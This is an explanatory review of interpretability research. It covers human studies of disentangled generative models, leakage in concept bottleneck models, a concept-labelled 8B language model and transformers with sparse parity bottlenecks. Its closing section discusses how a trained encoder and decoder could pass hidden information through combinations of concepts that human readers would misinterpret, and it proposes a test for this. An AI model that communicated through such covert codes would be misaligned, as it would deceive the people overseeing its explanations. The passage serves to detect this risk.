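The researchers used dSprites, MNIST digits and a new dataset called Sinelines, in which each example is a straight line plus a wave. For dSprites and Sinelines, 15 people recruited online tried three models each: an autoencoder without noise, an ordinary VAE, and a generator controlled by the true factors. For MNIST, a separate group of 15 tried each model. These included InfoGAN, which trains its generator against a second network, and a β-TCVAE that had learned from digit labels, so that one control selected the digit. All the models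 in this table had five latents:

| Data | Model | DCI disentanglement | Questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% |
| MNIST | Autoencoder | – | 38% |
| MNIST | VAE | – | 40% |
| MNIST | InfoGAN | – | 51% |
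| MNIST | β-TCVAE | – | 62% |
| MNIST | β-TCVAE with digit labels | – | 73% |

On the rendered data, people tended to do better when a model's features aligned more closely with the true factors. But they failed a quarter of the dSprites questions even with one control for each true factor, so perfect alignment did not make the task easy. On MNIST, the ordinary VAE was hardly better than the autoencoder. The β-TCVAE did better, and the model with labels did best. The study did not include a β-VAE with a high β, so it does not show whether a tighter capacity limit alone would have helped.

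In a smaller study, ten students described what they were doing and wrote labels for the controls. Those who labelled the digit control all gave it essentially the same name, such as "number" or "class". For one latent of the β-TCVAE without labels, students wrote "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0".

A pilot participant using the dSprites VAE noticed that two controls moved the shape diagonally, but found this confusing and resorted to trial and error. This was only one person, and the movement was also nonlinear, but a diagonal code may be harder to use than the simple blob example suggests.

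The difference between the best and worst models may be larger than the averages suggest. People who did not understand the controls often moved them one at a time and watched the match percentage, which sometimes worked. The researchers also excluded anyone who solved none of the seven digit questions. With ten latents, 42% of participants remained for the autoencoder and 88% for the model with labels, so the exclusions removed more failures from the autoencoder's results.

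Doubling the number of latents from five to ten barely changed the average share of questions people solved with the labelled model, which went from 73% to 71%. But in the student study, people's rating of how well they understood the model's latents fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Ross and colleagues suspect that 100 latents would exceed people's working memory unless only a few mattered at once.

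They also tried a more conventional test, where people saw a picture and said whether one latent was low, medium or high, using example pictures for comparison. On Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time for the autoencoder and only 65% for the true factors. One participant described just matching the pictures. This was easier with the autoencoder because its examples were less varied. It was harder with the true factors because they include phase, and a wave with a phase near zero looks almost the same as one shifted by a full cycle. A matching test can therefore rank an unreadable code above a readable one, which is a reason to be cautious about automated interpretability scores that also rely on examples.

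### Concepts named in advance

If labels help people so much, researchers could name all the features before training. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues took this approach in 2020 when they introduced concept bottleneck models. Researchers choose a list of concepts, label the training examples with them, and train one unit to predict each concept. A second network then predicts the target from these units alone. For a photograph of a bird, the units might stand for wing colour and bill shape, and the target might be the species. If a unit is wrong, a person can correct it and see whether the prediction improves.

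However, a unit that predicts its concept may also carry other information, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the unit for red wings outputs 0.91 for one species and 0.97 for another. Both values mean "yes", so the unit is right about the wings, but the second network can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that producing such graded outputs projects the input into fewer dimensions while preserving some of its structure. The second network can then predict the target with high accuracy even when the concepts themselves carry little information about it.

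*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective, which rewards each unit for carrying its concept but does not penalise it for carrying anything else. In principle, a unit could encode the entire image and still satisfy the objective. Limiting the number of units does not limit how much information each one carries, and the same is true of limiting the number of active features in a sparse autoencoder.

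For a unit Z_j that depends only on the input X, the information divides into two parts:

$$I(X;Z_j) = I(Z_j;C_j) + I(X;Z_j\,|\,C_j)$$

Here C_j is the labelled concept. The first term is what the unit reveals about the concept, and the second is what it reveals about the input once the concept is known. Almudévar and colleagues penalise only the second term, using

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z_j\,|\,x)\,\|\,q(z_j\,|\,c_j)\big)$$

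This penalty is like the KL term of a VAE, but the reference distribution depends on the concept's label. For a yes/no concept, the reference distribution has a mean of 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. The unit's distribution and the reference distribution have the same spread, so the penalty becomes a squared distance from 3 or −3. It pulls the unit's output for every bird with red wings towards 3, whatever the species.

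To measure leakage, they left some factors off the list of concepts and estimated how much information the layer still held about those factors beyond what the listed concepts revealed. The table gives this as a share of each missing factor's entropy, averaged over the factors they treated as relevant to the task.

| Model | Leakage, robot arm | Accuracy, robot arm | Leakage, 3DShapes | Accuracy, 3DShapes | Leakage, birds | Accuracy, birds |
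|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Low penalty | 10.7% | 92.7% | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Medium penalty | 6.7% | 46.0% | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| High penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The robot arm and 3DShapes models had to predict an object's shape from concepts that reveal little about it, such as size and colour. The ordinary model was almost perfectly accurate, but two other kinds of model, which turned the concept predictions into yes/no answers before using them, reached only 24% and 30% accuracy. The ordinary model's accuracy must therefore have come mostly from information that the concept names don't cover. Someone reading its units would think it worked out the shape from size and colour.

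The 3DShapes results also show that the leakage measure can miss important information in the layer. With a low penalty, the layer held little information about the colours of the floor and walls, but the model still predicted the shape perfectly, so the layer must have kept information about the shape itself.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, even the highest penalty lowered leakage only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all leakage is difficult on such varied data. They argue that lower accuracy is not a fault if the listed concepts don't contain enough information for the task. But when the list is incomplete, someone who needs an accurate model has to choose between accuracy and a faithful explanation.

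The penalty also makes corrections easier to define. In an ordinary model, no fixed value stands for "yes", so researchers often use the 95th percentile of the unit's usual outputs. Correcting several concepts this way sometimes made predictions worse. Models with a low or medium penalty benefited most from corrections on CIFAR-10 and the bird photographs. On a set of animal photographs, where leakage was already low, all the models performed about equally.

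### A price on the concept layer

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, presented at the ICLR conference, put a price on all the information that the concept layer carries about the input:

$$\text{loss} = \text{target error} + \text{concept error} + \beta\, I(X;C)$$

In this formula, C is the output of the concept layer. The penalty applies to wanted and unwanted information alike, so the concept labels are needed to preserve the wanted part. The researchers tried one version that estimates the mutual information directly and one that replaces it with a simpler bound.

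They applied both to six families of concept bottleneck models, using three sets of photographs: birds (CUB), animals (AwA2) and a more varied set (aPY). The table compares the accuracy of four kinds of model with and without the directly estimated penalty. ProbCBM represents uncertainty about the concepts, IntCEM is trained to make use of corrections, and AR-CBM accounts for dependence between concepts.

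| Model | CUB | CUB, penalty | AwA2 | AwA2, penalty | aPY | aPY, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, graded outputs | 70.8% | 72.6% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| ProbCBM | 71.8% | 73.4% | 88.0% | 88.3% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| IntCEM | 75.9% | 77.3% | 88.4% | 88.6% | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| AR-CBM | 76.1% | 77.4% | 88.4% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 87.9% |
| No concept layer | 91.9% | – | 89.3% | – | 86.6% | – |

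The penalty helped on CUB, but the best concept model remained 14 percentage points behind the unrestricted one. Results on AwA2 were mixed, although the abstract describes consistent improvement. On aPY, the standard model gained six points. Some penalised models beat the unrestricted classifier there, but IntCEM and AR-CBM also beat it without the penalty.

Leakage on CUB generally fell. A score for unwanted information within individual concepts dropped from 4.7 to 2.0 in the standard model but hardly changed in a model that used yes/no concepts and trained its two parts separately.

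To test corrections, Galliamov and colleagues replaced randomly chosen groups of predicted concepts with the true ones. The penalty raised the standard model's accuracy, averaged over different numbers of corrected groups, from 54% to 65% on CUB and from 85% to 92% on AwA2. Puzzlingly, both CUB figures are lower than the accuracy these models reached without corrections in the main comparison, so the benefit of the penalty is clearer than the benefit of the corrections.

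When the researchers replaced 64 of the CUB concepts with random ones, the penalised model scored 29%, slightly worse than the ordinary model's 32%. This is arguably a good sign, because a model that relies on its concepts should fail when they are meaningless.

It is less certain that tighter capacity caused the improvements. Some ordinary models carried less information about the input than their penalised versions, and Galliamov and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary models discarding useful information. Tests of six values of β were inconclusive. The penalised models also needed slight changes to their design, so the penalty was not the only difference.

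The two studies seem to disagree about whether reducing leakage costs accuracy. This may be because Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left out concepts that could help with the task. With a fuller list, a model gains less from encoding other information. In both studies, the labels supply the meaning of each feature, and the capacity limit can only make the feature match its label more closely. A concept that nobody listed has no unit of its own, however much capacity the layer has. Neither study asked people to use the resulting models.

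### Thirty thousand concepts in a language model

Labelling concepts by hand is feasible for a set of bird photographs but not for the text used to train a language model. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, automated the process at the company Guide Labs:

1. A language model wrote about 500 million short tags for passages from 6.6 million documents.
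2. The researchers grouped similar tags, discarded incoherent groups, and used a language model to name the rest and merge near-duplicates.
3. They trained a smaller model to label 1.5 trillion tokens of text with the resulting concepts.

The final list has 33,732 labels. Nearly all describe content, about 80 describe tone, and only 8 are specifically relevant to alignment.

Madsen and colleagues then trained Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that fills in masked tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Just before the output, a concept module divides the activations h into three parts:

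$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts. The second, û, is a weighted sum of directions for a larger set of unnamed features, and ε is the remainder. The output layer is linear, so researchers can calculate exactly how much each concept raises or lowers the score of a possible token. They can also strengthen or weaken a concept by changing its weight.

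This design does not limit the information reaching the output, despite the name "concept bottleneck". The remainder is defined as h − k̂ − û, so the three parts always add up to the original activations. During training, the researchers randomly drop the remainder to reduce the model's reliance on it, but in normal use they keep it. The module makes the unexplained part visible, which is an advantage over a model in which that part is hidden in the named units.

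The named units can still carry information that their names don't describe. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also carries information about gender. The calculated effect of this unit on the output would be exact, but its label would be incomplete.

The labels apply to whole passages, which creates another difficulty. If k_t is the activation of a concept at token t, the model calculates the probability that the concept appears somewhere in the passage as

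$$1 - \prod_t (1-k_t)$$

where the product covers the masked tokens. A hundred activations of only 0.03 give a probability of 0.95. The model can therefore satisfy this part of the loss without identifying any particular token as the place where the concept appears.

Madsen and colleagues compared models with and without the module over three orders of magnitude of training compute. They report that the module shifted the models' scaling for the worse by a small, fixed amount that did not grow with size. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Those models also differ from it in data and design, so this comparison does not isolate the module's effect on performance.

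The evidence on readability comes in two parts. In a human study, nine people saw words that were unusually common in passages with a particular label. They judged that 55% of the word lists formed a recognisable concept and that 17% were incoherent or noisy. Eight people then rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing where the names came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, from 1 to 5 |
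|---|---|
| Automated concept list | 3.98 |
| Another person | 3.50 |
| Concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Nearby concept in a subject classification | 2.08 |

This supports the names on the list, but the words came from labelled text, not from Steerling-8B's activations, so people did not test whether the names fit the model's own units. The researchers tested that with other measures, such as using a language model to check whether the words a concept promotes match its name. They report that concept prediction, the separation of named from unnamed features, the share of predictions passing through concepts, and the match with names all improved with more compute.

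### Sparse features inside the transformer

The ParityTransformer has its bottlenecks deeper in the network, but its features are not named in advance. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) put a sparse code before every feed-forward network in a GPT-2-style language model. Each feed-forward network receives only a reconstruction from the few features that remain active. These features are therefore part of the model's computation, unlike those from a sparse autoencoder fitted later.

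Storing and searching a large dictionary at every layer would be expensive. Mack and colleagues avoid this by calculating most feature directions from the features' numbers. They write the number in binary and, for each coordinate of the direction, count the ones in a particular subset of its digits. An even count gives a positive entry and an odd count a negative one. With suitable subsets, any two directions are nearly perpendicular. For activations with d dimensions, the dot product of two directions is at most

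$$\frac{2}{\sqrt d} + \frac{1}{d}$$

in size, or about 0.06 when d is 1,024. The method can produce d² such directions, about a million in this case. The model searches them in stages, examining only features linked to those it has already selected.

The directions are fixed before training, on the assumption that almost any nearly perpendicular set will work. Training determines what each feature represents. The researchers found that positive and negative values of the same feature usually represented unrelated concepts, so they treated each sign as a separate feature when interpreting the model.

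The bottlenecked models had about 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters and were trained on 20 billion tokens. Ordinary transformers of the same sizes reached about the same loss with 2.1 and 3 billion tokens. The bottlenecked models also took longer to process each token. Together, these differences meant that the versions with two search stages needed about 14 times the training time of the ordinary model at the smaller size and 8 times at the larger one. This overhead is much larger than the one reported for Steerling-8B, but the bottleneck restricts far more of the computation.

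Attention still reads the residual stream directly, so information can travel between tokens without passing through a sparse code. In the vision transformer with attention bottlenecks, the unrestricted part is the processing within each patch. Mack and colleagues tried placing their bottleneck before attention too. The loss was similar, but the features seemed harder to interpret.

The researchers compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders fitted to ordinary transformers. The ParityTransformer did better at identifying known concepts from a few features and showed almost no absorption, but it scored lower on automated interpretability. Changing its answers on three simple language tasks took fewer feature edits. When the researchers strengthened individual features, a language model rated the ParityTransformer's text higher for fluency and for how clearly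 it expressed the target concept.

These tests involved no human readers, and some are weak evidence that the features are meaningful. Mack and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders with random directions or activation patterns scored as well as trained ones on automated interpretability, probing and editing. The ParityTransformer's design gives a stronger guarantee than any of these scores that its feed-forward networks use the features, but it does not guarantee that a person can read them.

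### Short lists for another network to read

The research organisation Transluce has proposed a different method, called Predictive Concept Decoders. An encoder turns a language model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder must answer questions about the model's behaviour from that list. The capacity limit applies to the explanation, so the original model can remain unchanged.

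A short list suits people's limited working memory, but like a compressed file, it can contain information that a person can't read. Choosing 10 concepts from a list of 30,000 can convey about 127 bits, even without recording how active each one is. An encoder and decoder trained together could use particular combinations of concepts as a private code, and a person reading the concepts one by one would take them to mean something else. Replacing the concepts with short written descriptions would not prevent this, because two networks can also learn to use ordinary words with unusual meanings.

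A direct test would be to give the same list to people, or to a separate model that knows only the concepts' labels. If the original decoder answers correctly but the new readers cannot, the list contains information that its labels do not convey.
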